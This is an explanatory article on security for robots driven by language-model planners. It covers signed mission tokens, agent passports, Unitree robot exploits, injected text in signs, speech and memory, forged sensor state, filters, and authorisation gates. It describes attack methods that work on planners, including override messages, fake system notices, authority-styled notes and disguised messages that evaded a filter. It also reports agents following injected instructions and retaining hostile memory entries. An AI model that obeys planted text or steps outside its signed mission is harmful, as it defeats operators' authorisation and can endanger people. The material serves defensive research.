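SROS2 can identify the program behind a velocity command, but it doesn't record who wanted the robot to move or why. *AuthGuard-R*, which Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava of India's National Institute of Technology Warangal proposed in September 2026, adds this record as a signed mission token. In their example, a hospital operator asks a robot to take a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Software converts the request into a structured mission and prompts the operator to clarify anything ambiguous. The operator then checks the mission and signs it.

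The mission has 13 fields:

M = (mid, rid, issuer, task, actions, objects, regions, limits, guards, expiry, nonce, riskPolicy, version).

The first three fields identify the mission, the robot and the principal who issued the mission. The task field describes the job in ordinary language. The next five specify what the robot may do, which objects it may handle, where it may go, what numerical limits apply and what conditions must hold. The expiry field sets a deadline, and the nonce is a fresh value for each mission. The last two fields specify which actions need extra approval and which version of the format the mission uses.

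The operator's signature σ and the complete token T are

σ = Sign(sk, H(tag ‖ Encode(M))) and T = (M, σ, cert).

Here sk is the operator's private key, cert is the certificate for checking the signature, H is a hash function that reduces data to a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Encode converts the mission into bytes in a fixed (canonical) way. Without this rule, two computers might write the same fields in a different order, and a genuine signature would fail verification. Two different missions must also never produce the same bytes, because a signature on one would then be valid for the other. The tag marks the data as a robot mission, so an attacker cannot reuse a signature the operator made for another purpose.

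If someone changes Station 101 to Station 103 after the operator has signed, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. The signature cannot correct the operator's own mistakes, so an operator who confirms the wrong station has authorised a delivery there.

Before the robot acts, an authorisation gate checks the certificate, signature, format and expiry time. It then looks up the mission in a registry, which keeps a lasting record of whether each mission is active, completed, revoked or expired, and compares the robot identifier in the token with the robot's own. The gate must complete these checks before it determines whether the proposed action is within the mission, which is a matter for the tool layer.

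### Replay, rollback and the wrong robot

The registry stops an attacker from reusing a genuine token. Suppose the hospital robot delivers the medicine at 14:10, and an attacker submits a copy of the token at 14:20. The signature is still valid and the deadline has not passed, but the registry lists the mission as completed, so the gate rejects the token. *AuthGuard-R* includes a proof that replay cannot succeed as long as the registry is correct and keeps its records.

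That condition can fail in an ordinary crash. If the robot restarts at 14:15 and restores its registry from a 14:00 backup, the record will again show the mission as active. The copied token would then pass at 14:20 without anyone forging a signature. The nonce does not prevent this, because the gate has lost its record of the nonce's earlier use. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore call for reliable storage, a counter that can only increase, or a trusted copy of the registry's state on another machine.

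The expiry time limits the damage from a rollback. After 14:30 the gate would reject the old token whatever the registry showed, unless the attacker could also turn back the robot's clock. This is a good reason to keep missions short, since a month-long patrol would give an attacker much more time to exploit a restored backup.

The robot identifier stops someone from using the token on a different machine. If an attacker sends the hospital token to a second robot, its gate detects the mismatch and rejects the mission. Changing the identifier in the token would invalidate the signature. Tying a token to one robot matters most when robots accept the same commands but differ in strength, since an order that is harmless for a small delivery robot could be dangerous for an industrial arm.

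The comparison only works if the robot has a trustworthy record of its own identity. An attacker may be able to alter a name that arrives over the network, so Chepuri and Srivastava suggest taking the identity from a device certificate, a secure chip or the robot's SROS2 enclave. The enclave is suitable only if each robot has its own, because robots that share one have the same SROS2 identity and the gate cannot use it to tell them apart.

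There is little experimental evidence for these checks. The prototype passed 16 unit tests, and in a separate set of hand-built attacks it rejected one replayed mission and one token meant for another robot, both of which a safety check alone accepted. These results show that the checks are implemented, but two cases are too few to show how well they would resist a determined attacker. The paper's larger test, with 240 trials on two language models, covered planners that departed from their missions, not replay or robot identity. None of the tests used a physical robot or a running ROS 2 system.

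The proofs also do not cover a stolen signing key, because an attacker who has one can create new missions that pass every identity check. For riskier actions, the design can require approval from a second person or a larger group, so one stolen key would not be enough. The attacker could still create ordinary missions until the owner revoked the key.

### Signed MCP messages and agent passports

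A mission token records what a person authorised, but a tool server must also identify the agent calling it. MCP already supports access tokens, which show that a client may connect. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding an "agent passport" and a signature on every message. The passport is a signed credential that links an agent's name and public key to a particular server address. The agent combines a hash of the message's contents with the passport number, the time and a random nonce, then signs the result with its private key.

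The server checks the signature and rejects any nonce it has seen before. By default, it also rejects messages sent more than five minutes ago, plus a minute to allow for inaccurate clocks. That window suits office software better than moving machines. If an attacker held back a command and delivered it four minutes later, the server would not have seen its nonce and could accept it, even if someone had since stepped in front of the robot. Sharif lets operators shorten the window to 30 seconds, which is still a long time for a robot arm.

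Servers also need to store each nonce for as long as its message remains valid. Sharif allows them to keep the list in ordinary memory, but a restart would erase it and let an attacker replay recent messages. This is the same weakness as the registry rollback in *AuthGuard-R*, although here it lasts only minutes.

How much a passport proves depends on who signed it. Sharif defines five trust levels, from 0 to 4. A passport that an agent signs for itself stays at level 0, which offers no more assurance than MCP does today. Higher levels require a recognised authority to sign the passport, and level 4 adds a security audit and live checks for revoked passports. Below level 4, a server may keep accepting a stolen key until the passport expires. The passport also has no field for the human principal, so it identifies the agent that made a request but not the person whose task the agent was carrying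 out.

Sharif extends signing to tool descriptions, so that a client can detect when a server has changed one since the last visit. The draft states that a signature proves who wrote a description but does not make the tool safe. A malicious server can validly sign its own harmful instructions.

MCPS is an Internet-Draft, a working document rather than a standard. Its author can replace it at any time, and each version expires after six months at most. The version of August 21, 2026 is intended for the standards track, but the "sharif" in its filename marks it as an individual submission, not one adopted by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Its header says it expires on February 22, 2027, while the boilerplate notice below says September 14, 2026. The design also relies on the client and server negotiating their security features, and it is unclear how this would work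 now that MCP has dropped its opening handshake. A robot builder could test the ideas, but shouldn't expect other companies' MCP software to support them.

### Unitree's shared keys

Weak device identity has already exposed commercial robots. Unitree, a Chinese company, makes four-legged and humanoid robots that use Bluetooth to set up their Wi-Fi connection. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed serious flaws in this setup process. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that the robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages with keys that were built into the firmware and that Makris had published in July. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) added that the robots used a fixed word to check whether a user was legitimate.

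The encryption therefore did not distinguish the owner from anyone else who had the keys. Another flaw let an attacker run commands with full control of the onboard computer. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the Go2, G1, H1 and B2 models among those affected. The researchers warned that one compromised robot could take over others within Bluetooth range without human help. An attacker with full control of the onboard computer could also read any SROS2 keys on it or switch off an authorisation gate running there.

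In August 2026, a researcher named Laflamme disclosed new flaws in the G1 EDU humanoid. Unitree's cloud service had been giving out a robot's encryption key without checking that the requesting account belonged to the robot's owner. According to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), Unitree added an ownership check within about two months of the report and paid a $5,000 bounty. Laflamme had tested spreading the attack between robots on only two machines in one room, so it is uncertain how far it would spread through a warehouse.

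The ownership check closed the route to other people's robots, but the weaknesses on the robot itself may remain. The Hacker News could not confirm in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that Unitree had released corrected firmware. As of August 27, owners could still obtain the keys to their own robots, so someone who took over an owner's account might be able to get them too.

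## Input integrity: checking what the planner reads

Even a robot with sound keys and certificates can act on malicious input, because an authenticated camera will still photograph a sign that an attacker has put up. Input checks therefore have to deal with both unauthorized instructions in text and false descriptions of the world.

### How a scene becomes text

A planner that accepts only text needs other software to describe its surroundings. Text recognition reads the words on a box, speech recognition transcribes whatever the microphone picks up, and another program turns a laser scanner's distances into phrases such as "front: clear". Retrieved documents, tool results and stored memories are usually text already. The application puts all of this into the planner's context alongside the operator's task, and the model has to infer from wording and position which sentences it should obey.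 A vision-language model can skip the text-recognition step, but it has the same problem because it reads any words in the image itself.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, write the planner's picture of the world at step t as

Sₜ = ⟨Oₜ, Rₜ, Qₜ, Fₜ⟩.

The planner π produces a plan Aₜ = π(U, Sₜ) from the user's instruction U and a description Sₜ. The description contains the objects and their properties (O), the relations between them (R), what the robot can do with them at this stage of the task (Q), and the feedback from earlier actions (F). Because the plan depends on Sₜ, an attacker can change it without touching U. A false entry placing the medicine on a different table would be enough, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it because it contains none.

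The remedy depends on where the false information enters the system. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes hostile signs, distorted images and forged state, in which the sensors work correctly but someone has changed the map, position or object list that the planner receives. Neither better cameras nor a rule against obeying signs would help against forged state.

### What RIPA measured

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested attacks through text, speech and range readings on a simulated TurtleBot3 running ROS 2. The robot read a label on an object and passed the words to a language model, which chose between zone A and zone B. A fixed program then converted the choice into a velocity command. An attack succeeded if the robot headed for zone B when it should have gone to zone A.

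Dorzhiev tested three hostile messages 100 times each on five models. One message openly told the model to drop its task, another imitated a system notice on a new line, and the third imitated the markers that chat software uses to separate instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Open override | Imitated system notice | Imitated chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |
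| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average was 83.5%. Model size did not reliably predict resistance. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and the smallest model followed every message every time, while two models of intermediate size always ignored the open override. Dorzhiev suspects that their training had targeted typical override phrases, but did not test this. The models also differed in family and hosting service, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

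The attack that succeeded in 61% of runs had succeeded in all five runs of a smaller sample. If each run independently had a 61% chance of success, about one in 12 such samples would show five successes, so a small sample can easily mislead. Dorzhiev also counted timeouts as failed attacks. These were the 15% of runs in which the hosting service took more than eight seconds to answer. Excluding them would raise the rate to about 72%.

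The large number of runs makes each cell of the table more reliable, but all 1,500 attack runs used the same three messages, so the 83.5% average does not estimate how often a new attack would work. The design also gave the models little chance to resist, because the legitimate instruction arrived in the same label text as the hostile one and there was no separate order from an operator to compare it with.

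Dorzhiev tested speech with computer-generated recordings, transcribing each once with OpenAI's Whisper model and giving the transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. The open override and the imitated system notice succeeded every time. The message with chat markers succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, and the other timed out. Whisper's transcript of that message had a word error rate of 91.7%, yet it worked more often than the typed version, which suggests that the markers contributed little. Nobody played the recordings aloud in a room, and the text-recognition test used five computer-generated images, so the results leave out most of the noise that a real microphone or camera would add.

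In the range-sensor attack, the attacker published false laser scans in place of the real ones. A program grouped the 360 laser distances into eight directions and wrote a description of them into the system prompt, the part of the context that normally holds the developer's standing instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned the robot when the scans showed an obstacle ahead, and stopped it when they showed obstacles in all eight directions or in every direction except straight ahead. The attack succeeded in all 90 runs.

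That 100% is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, since a planner should turn away from an obstacle that appears in its scan. It mainly shows that nothing in the system checked the scan. The attacker also needed access to an unsecured ROS 2 network, and with that access could have driven the wheels directly. SROS2 would deny an outsider that access. Dorzhiev studies the subtler attack because its logs would show an investigator a robot responding sensibly to obstacles. A monitor that checked only commands would also find nothing wrong.

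### Newer models and more varied messages

The RIPA models were small or already dated by late 2026, but attacks also succeeded against newer ones. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) connected a robot arm to coding agents, which are models that write and run their own programs. In the injection tests, an attacker had altered an email, a supplier's update or the output of a robot driver that the agent had to read to carry out a user's harmless request. Attacks succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases with GPT-6-Astra, depending on how much reasoning it used, and in 82% with GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Terra. No agent refused a task or asked for confirmation.

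Those percentages correspond to nine or ten successes out of 11 cases, so the differences between models mean very little. All the injection cases ran in simulation, and the five trials on a physical arm covered other risks. Sun and Zhang counted an attack on the robot's configuration as successful once the agent changed the file, whether or not the arm then moved.

Injected instructions have succeeded less often against software agents without robots. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that these instructions compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so neither newer nor larger models were reliably safer. The tasks and messages differ too much from Sun and Zhang's to show that robots are easier to attack. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) found similarly wide variation among 12 vision-language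 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when they read hostile text in scenes meant for wearable devices. Attacks worked best on tasks that required a judgement or practical guidance, such as navigation.

Whether a planner follows a printed note depends as much on the note's wording as on the model. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot's table with three baskets and a printed note, then asked three models to plan a sorting task. They tried 20 notes, with three layouts and three versions of the operator's command. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the notes in 29.4% of trials, GPT-4o in 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%.

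Notes that resembled ordinary workplace labels never worked. Notes attributed to an operator, a system or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Stating the sorting rule in the command helped the attacker by providing a rule to rewrite. The success rate of notes that rewrote the rule rose from 0% to 20% on GPT-4o and to 38% on Gemini.

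In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, which shows that the models had read the text and deferred to it. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low attack success rate mostly to its overlooking text in the scene, and a more conspicuous note might work better. They used still images and did not move a robot, so these figures measure only the models' plans.

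### Filtering hostile text

RIPA filters text and transcribed speech in two stages before the planner receives them. The first stage uses fixed rules to detect suspicious words, imitated system notices, chat markers and any message that names both zones. The filter passes messages that trigger no rule straight to the planner and blocks those that name both zones. Any other suspicious message goes to a second language model, which classifies it as safe or malicious. If that check fails to run, the filter blocks the message.

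The filter stopped every attack that matched its known patterns. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised messages in five categories and ran each one 30 times: synonyms, invented business reasons, altered encoding, claims of authority and false context. Of the 570 trials, 58 (10.2%) sent the robot to the wrong zone. All 58 came from two messages, one with synonyms (30 of 30 trials) and one with altered encoding (28 of 30). The filter missed three more messages, for a total of five of the 19, but the planner did not act on those three.

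All of the messages that got through had passed the first stage as clean, so the second model never checked them. The filter's strength therefore depended on the first stage's list of words and patterns, which an attacker who knows the list can avoid. A better second model would not have helped with these messages unless it also checked text that the first stage had cleared.

The rule that blocks commands naming two zones accounted for at least nine of the 14 disguised messages that the filter stopped, and in an earlier evaluation a simplified version of the rules had let through 52.6%. Dorzhiev also reports no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone. The rule would block an ordinary errand such as "take the box from zone A to zone B" because it names two. The test therefore doesn't show whether the filter could work in a warehouse where most jobs have a starting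 point and a destination.

The filter did not inspect the range-sensor channel. Even if it had, "front: blocked" would have looked normal, because an uncompromised sensor program would write the same text.

Samarakoon and colleagues compared three simpler defences on the same photographs: adding a warning to the prompt, asking the same model to check the plan in a fresh conversation, and covering all text in the image before the model saw it.

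| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masked in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning is the simplest option, but how well it worked depended on the model. Even with the warning, GPT-4o followed two of the notes in every trial that used the most detailed command. Masking worked for all three models because the hostile words never reached them. But masking would also stop a robot from reading a medicine label or a shelf number, so it suits only jobs that need no reading.

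### Signs that a robot should obey

Masking also hides signs that the robot should heed. A robot that ignores every notice will drive through wet paint or put food in a broken microwave. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this difficulty trust boundary confusion. The same words can be a useful warning in one place and an attack in another, and the image doesn't show who put them there.

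They tested seven models on helpful and misleading text in images, in both image editing and robot manipulation. In their comparison of defences, undefended GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but it appeared resistant because it ignored nearly all the text, including all but 3.7% of the helpful text. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45.3% of the helpful text and 5.5% of the misleading text.

Their defence divides the work among three models. One lists the instructions visible in the scene, another judges whether the user's intention or the sign should take priority, and a third makes the plan. Misleading text succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. Six of the seven systems followed at least 90% of the helpful text, while the seventh, based on DeepSeek-VL-7B, followed 38%. The division mattered, because Gemini followed almost no helpful text when it used the judge alone. But the judge is still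 a language model reading words that an attacker may have chosen, so a good average doesn't guarantee that it will resist a message written to deceive it.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label is a tag, set outside the planner, that records which channel a piece of data came from. Labels let a system decide what a message may change without guessing whether the message is malicious. *AuthGuard-R* uses eight labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieval, memory and model. For each field of a mission, a policy lists the labels that may change it. For example, a trusted sensor can update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor can change the destination.

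In the hospital example, the robot is taking medicine to Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice that the station has closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The planner may well propose the new destination. The gate compares this proposal with the signed mission and rejects it, without needing to check whether the notice is genuine. The robot can then stop or ask the operator, who can sign a new version of the mission if the station really has closed.

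The formal version of this separation between observations and authority is a noninterference result. Let ℒ_f be the set of labels allowed to change a protected field f. If an attacker controls only sources with labels outside ℒ_f, the attacker's advantage, meaning the chance of changing the value of f that the gate uses, is

Adv^prov = 0.

The gate takes f only from the latest mission with a valid signature, and inputs from the other sources cannot change f. This holds after each input, so it holds after any number of them.

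The zero result depends on software always assigning and enforcing the labels correctly. If a bug passes recognised text into the operator's channel, the proof no longer applies. Speech is particularly hard to label because one microphone picks up both the operator and strangers. *AuthGuard-R* treats speech as an untrusted observation by default, which is safe but means the robot won't follow a spoken change of plan until someone authenticates it.

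Labels also become harder to follow inside the planner. A language model combines all its inputs into one answer, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence led it to choose a particular shelf. Its output therefore gets the label "model", whatever it read. This labelling protects the fields that the mission fixes, but hostile text can still influence choices that the mission leaves open, such as which of two permitted corridors to take. A vaguer mission leaves more of these choices open.

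The paper's 240 live trials support this division of labour. The planner followed an injected change in 23 of 120 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 86 of 120 with Qwen2.5 7B. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. However, the test software assigned the labels, so the trials did not show whether a working robot could label its inputs correctly.

Keeping observations away from the part of the system that sets goals can help even without signatures. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied a design with separate language-model modules for planning, acting and verifying. All three read the task field, and an injection there usually diverted the robot at a median of step 0 or 1. An injection through the observation field reached only the acting module and diverted the robot later, at a median between steps 5 and 19. Meanwhile, the planning module kept issuing legitimate subtasks that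 the robot could return to. The delay would also give a monitor more time to react.

### When a trusted source is wrong

A label records where information entered the system but does not show whether it is true. If a trusted laser scanner reports an obstacle that does not exist, the report still gets the right label and the policy accepts it. *AuthGuard-R* acknowledges the same limitation for location. A robot that is in Room 103 but calculates its position as Room 101 can pass the destination check and deliver to the wrong room.

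Liu, Wang and colleagues built an attack around this weakness. They left the user's instruction alone and altered only the records of objects, positions or feedback that mattered to the attacker's goal, using the same format as the robot's own software. In three simulated environments, this outperformed earlier attacks by up to 89.32% in changing plans and up to 43.69% in producing the attacker's result. The second gain is smaller because changing the records does not change the environment itself. If a false record places a cup on the wrong table, the robot reaches for it there and grasps nothing. The researchers assume that the attacker can already influence some of the robot's state and do not specify how, so their results do not show how often an outsider could gain that influence.

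Comparing readings over time can expose some false reports. Suppose a scanner produces a reading every Δt seconds, and d is the distance to the nearest object in one direction. For an object that stays in view, the change between readings should satisfy

|dₜ − dₜ₋₁| ≤ (v_robot + v_object)Δt + ε,

where the two speeds are the highest plausible ones and ε allows for measurement error. With ten readings a second, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person at 2 m/s, the distance should change by no more than about 0.3 m. The false scans in RIPA put obstacles at 0.3 m where the clear reading was 3.5 m. On a running robot, a jump of 3.2 m between readings would break the limit more than tenfold.

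A sudden jump in one distance reading could be real, because a person can step sideways into the beam, but eight simultaneous jumps, in every direction, are much harder to explain. An attacker could still stay within the limit on sudden changes by moving a false obstacle closer a little at a time.

A second kind of sensor makes that harder. A depth camera should also detect an obstacle straight ahead, and the wheels' rotation should agree with the change in estimated position. This helps only if the sensors can fail independently. Two cameras will both capture the same false sign, and two accurate sensors offer little protection if their data passes through one compromised computer. The comparison must also run outside the planner. If the planner receives both readings as text, it may accept whichever explanation the attacker supplies.

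Software must also decide what to do when the sensors disagree. Ignoring a real obstacle can cause a collision, so the cautious response is to slow down and look again, although this lets an attacker delay the robot with false warnings. Dorzhiev did not test any such checks. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, only four of the 58 attack records cover forged state directly, and the eight defence records in the same category mostly describe methods that use the robot's state to judge safety without checking whether that state is true.

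### Poisoned memory and retrieved documents

Retrieved documents may contain text that the operator has never read. A planner that looks up a maintenance manual needs its facts, but text in the manual should not be able to start a motor. Examples in the context that show the planner how to do a task carry a similar risk. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that used a few poisoned examples, without changing the model itself, to make it write faulty robot programs when certain words or objects appeared.

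A brief attack can have lasting effects if the robot stores false information in memory. Suppose a delivery robot reads a false notice on Monday and its software saves a summary that the north corridor is closed. By Thursday the notice is gone, but the planner retrieves the summary and treats it as the robot's own experience. Automatic summaries can also remove odd wording that might have revealed the attack, along with any record that the claim came from a notice.

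An agent can refuse to act on hostile text and still leave it in its notes. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested software agents that keep notes between sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised one injected rule and declined to follow it, but left the user to delete it, so the rule remained in later sessions. GPT-5.2 never carried out an injected request for unauthorised tool use, but it did not recognise the text as malicious and moved it to another file. A robot that stores notes in the same way could carry hostile text into its next job, though neither case involved a robot.

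A configuration file can preserve an attack in the same way. In one of Sun and Zhang's cases, a false email led the agent to reduce a joint's permitted rotation from 320 to 40 degrees. Every later task would run under the new limit, even if nobody opened the email again.

Liu and colleagues recommend checking information before the robot stores it, quarantining doubtful entries, setting expiry dates and keeping a way to undo poisoned entries. Stored information also needs to keep its provenance label. A summary of a sign should keep the label "camera", and a summary that mixes an operator's words with a sign's should have no more authority than the sign. These proposals have had little testing on robots. The attacks have had little study too, and only two of the survey's 58 attack records cover context and memory. Until there is better evidence, a cautious design would let the robot use memory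 to choose where to look but require a current sensor reading or a signed instruction before it acts on a stored entry.

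## Tool authority: limiting what the planner may do

Some false or hostile input will get past those checks, and a planner that acts on it will call the wrong tools or misuse the right ones. The tool-authority layer limits what such calls can do. It gives the planner only the permissions that the current task needs and checks each tool call against them, regardless of how the planner arrived at the call.

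### Permissions for one task

Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program should have no more access than its job requires. Software usually applies the rule to accounts, whose permissions stay the same from day to day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents narrower permissions that cover only the current task and change as the task does. With fixed permissions, a robot allowed to open every door because some deliveries require it could also open any door during a delivery that requires none.

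The hospital delivery in *AuthGuard-R* shows what a permission for one task might contain. The speed limit below is an added illustration.

| Limit on | What the mission permits | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Navigating, carrying, using obstacle sensors | Recording video |
| Objects | One medicine package | Any other package, however similar |
| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, the public corridor, Station 101 | Private offices and other stations |
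| Parameters | Speeds up to 0.8 m/s | Higher speeds, even if the robot's general limit allows them |
| Time | Until 14:30 | Any later delivery |

Permissions can also change during a mission. Once the robot has handed over the package, it no longer needs permission to pick it up. *SafeHarness* (2026), a defence for software agents, gives each tool a signed token that expires and allows a fixed number of calls. A robot that has to open a medicine drawer once could receive a token for a single opening, but the token would not specify which drawer.

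### Why a tool's name is too coarse

A list of permitted tool names leaves out most of the limits in the table. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a banking tool, `send_money`, which takes a recipient and an amount. If the rule limits only which tools the model may call, a manipulated model can still choose any recipient. Permission to use a robot's navigation tool likewise covers Station 101, Station 103 and every private office on the map.

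Permitting a tool by name alone is riskier when the tool is general-purpose. ROSClaw's `ros2_publish` can send a message on any topic, so permission to use it would cover the wheels, the arm and anything else that receives commands. Cardenas and colleagues therefore also check which topic, service or action a call uses and, optionally, which parameters it sets. A speed limit on `/cmd_vel` would achieve little if the planner could use another command topic or change the robot's settings. Their design separates discovery from permission, so the planner can learn that the robot has an arm without being allowed to move it. But the owner sets the list of permissions for the whole robot, so the robot could still go to either nursing station.

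The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) recommends tools with a single, clearly defined purpose, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes. For a robot, this could mean a tool that delivers to a numbered station instead of one that accepts raw velocity commands. The planner would still supply the station number, so something else has to check it.

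Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can label their own tools, for example as read-only or destructive. In a March post, the protocol's maintainers explain that these labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, and the maintainers advise using deterministic controls where guarantees are needed.

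Narrow permissions take work because someone has to write them for every task. *ToolFence* has a language model draft them from the user's authenticated request and the reviewed tool schemas. The model is given no web pages or other untrusted content, so an attacker cannot use those to influence the draft, but the model may still misinterpret the request. In *AuthGuard-R*, a model can also draft the mission that the operator signs, but an instruction such as "bring the package to the office" goes back to the operator until it identifies one package and one office.

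### A safe route to the wrong station

Suppose the delivery robot follows the notice redirecting it from Station 101 to Station 103. The corridor is clear and the robot is within the speed limit, so a safety monitor would not stop it. But the delivery is unauthorised, and the nurse at Station 101 doesn't get the medicine.

Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. For a plan P, their definition amounts to

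Hijack(P) = X(P) · S(P) · (1 − A(P)),

where each term is 0 or 1. X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, S is 1 if the safety check accepts every step, and A is 1 if the mission authorises every step. The result is 1 only for a plan that is feasible and safe but contains at least one unauthorised step.

An attacker could change more than the destination. The robot might carry a similar package with the wrong label, take a short cut through a private office, or switch on its camera "for verification". It might also exceed the mission's limit on speed or force while staying within the general safety limit. An attacker could also defeat the mission with false warnings that keep the robot waiting, and rejecting unauthorised actions would not get it moving again.

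### The authorisation predicate

Planners express actions in different ways, including structured tool calls, program code and ordinary sentences. Before the authorisation gate can judge a proposal, trusted software converts it into a standard form that lists the action type, object, start, destination, numerical parameters, tool and provenance. If an object is missing or ambiguous, the software must reject the proposal or ask for clarification, and may not substitute the nearest match. The gate then evaluates

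Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁(M, a, s, t) ∧ C₂(M, a, s, t) ∧ … ∧ Cₘ(M, a, s, t).

M is the signed mission, a is the proposed action, s is the robot's current state and t is the time. Each C is a check with a yes-or-no answer, and ∧ means "and". The predicate is false if any check fails, whereas in a combined trust score a correct package and a low speed might partly make up for a wrong destination. If the robot may use either of two corridors, the operator has to include both in the mission before signing it, because the planner cannot add one later.

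For the diverted delivery, the decision runs as follows:

1. The gate checks the mission token's signature, deadline, status and robot identifier. These all pass, because the notice has not altered the token.
2. It compares the action with the mission. Navigation, the package, the speed and the time are all acceptable, but Station 103 is not among the signed destinations. The gate rejects the action and records the reason.
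3. If the destination had matched, the gate would have checked whether enough people had approved the action.
4. With enough approvals, it would have updated the mission's status, written a log entry and accepted the action. The robot would still have needed the safety gate's agreement before moving.

The number of approvals depends on a risk score ρ, which takes account of the action, place, object, force, privacy and current state:

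Required approvals = 1 if ρ < τ₁; 2 if τ₁ ≤ ρ < τ₂; k if ρ ≥ τ₂.

One operator's approval might be enough for a trip along a public corridor, while entering a restricted room might also require a supervisor's. Handling hazardous material could require approval from k people in a larger group. The software calculates the score from the standard form of the action, so the planner cannot lower it by choosing a milder description. Each approval covers one action under one version of the mission, so permission to enter one restricted room does not apply to others.

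*AuthGuard-R* leaves the risk score and both thresholds to whoever deploys the robot. Low thresholds would produce many approval requests, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that people who see too many begin to approve them without reading them. An extra approver then adds little protection.

### Tests with constructed attacks and live planners

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested the gate without a planner, giving it 11 unauthorised actions and seven legitimate ones. A safety check alone accepted all 18, while the two gates together rejected every unauthorised action and accepted every legitimate one. The researchers deliberately built the attacks to pass the safety check, so the comparison proves that such a check can miss unauthorised actions but does not measure how often this would happen on a robot. Their breakdown by attack type accounts for only ten of the 11 attacks.

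Seven harmless actions are too few to show that the gate would rarely interrupt legitimate work. A gate that rejected a third of legitimate requests would still accept seven random ones in a row about once in 17 attempts.

The second test put language models in front of the gate. It covered six kinds of mission change, with ten runs of each for every combination of model and attack method. The fixed method used text from an untrusted source, such as a printed note, to suggest a change, with more insistent wording in each of up to three rounds. In the adaptive method, a second copy of the model read the planner's reply and revised the message. The table shows in how many of the ten runs the planner proposed the unauthorised change.

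| Change to the mission | Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed | Claude Haiku 4.5, adaptive | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Extra tool or sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Observation treated as an order | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Wider area | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Excessive parameter | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total out of 60** | **11** | **12** | **50** | **36** |

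Across the 240 trials, *AuthGuard-R* rejected all 109 unauthorised proposals. The researchers did not count it as a success for the gate when a planner ignored the attack, which makes the result easier to interpret. Claude's totals were low, but it agreed to swap the object in 17 of 20 runs, which is a serious weakness. The adaptive method was not always stronger than the fixed messages, and it did worse against Qwen.

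Neither model proposed using an extra tool or sensor in any of its 20 runs, so the live trials never tested that part of the gate. The only reported evidence for it is one constructed action and the unit tests. All 240 trials were attacks, so the figure of 109 out of 109 does not measure how often the gate would block a genuine update. Chepuri and Srivastava plan a full evaluation that would pair each unsigned change with an identical one signed by an operator, which the gate should accept.

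### Errors in the written policy

During an early run with Claude, the gate accepted one action that it should have rejected. The robot was meant to return to base only when its battery was low, but the policy omitted that condition. When the planner proposed returning to base, the gate followed the policy and accepted. The researchers added the condition and replayed the action, and the gate rejected it. They do not say whether they counted this action among the 109.

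More trials of the same kind would be unlikely to reveal such errors. The gate is deterministic, so it always returns the same decision for the same action, mission and state. When Claude proposed the same forbidden object ten times, the gate repeated the same comparison. If the policy had left out the object's identity, the gate would have accepted all ten proposals. Repeated runs help estimate how often an attack succeeds against a planner, because the planner's output varies, but testing the gate requires a range of different missions, conditions and actions.

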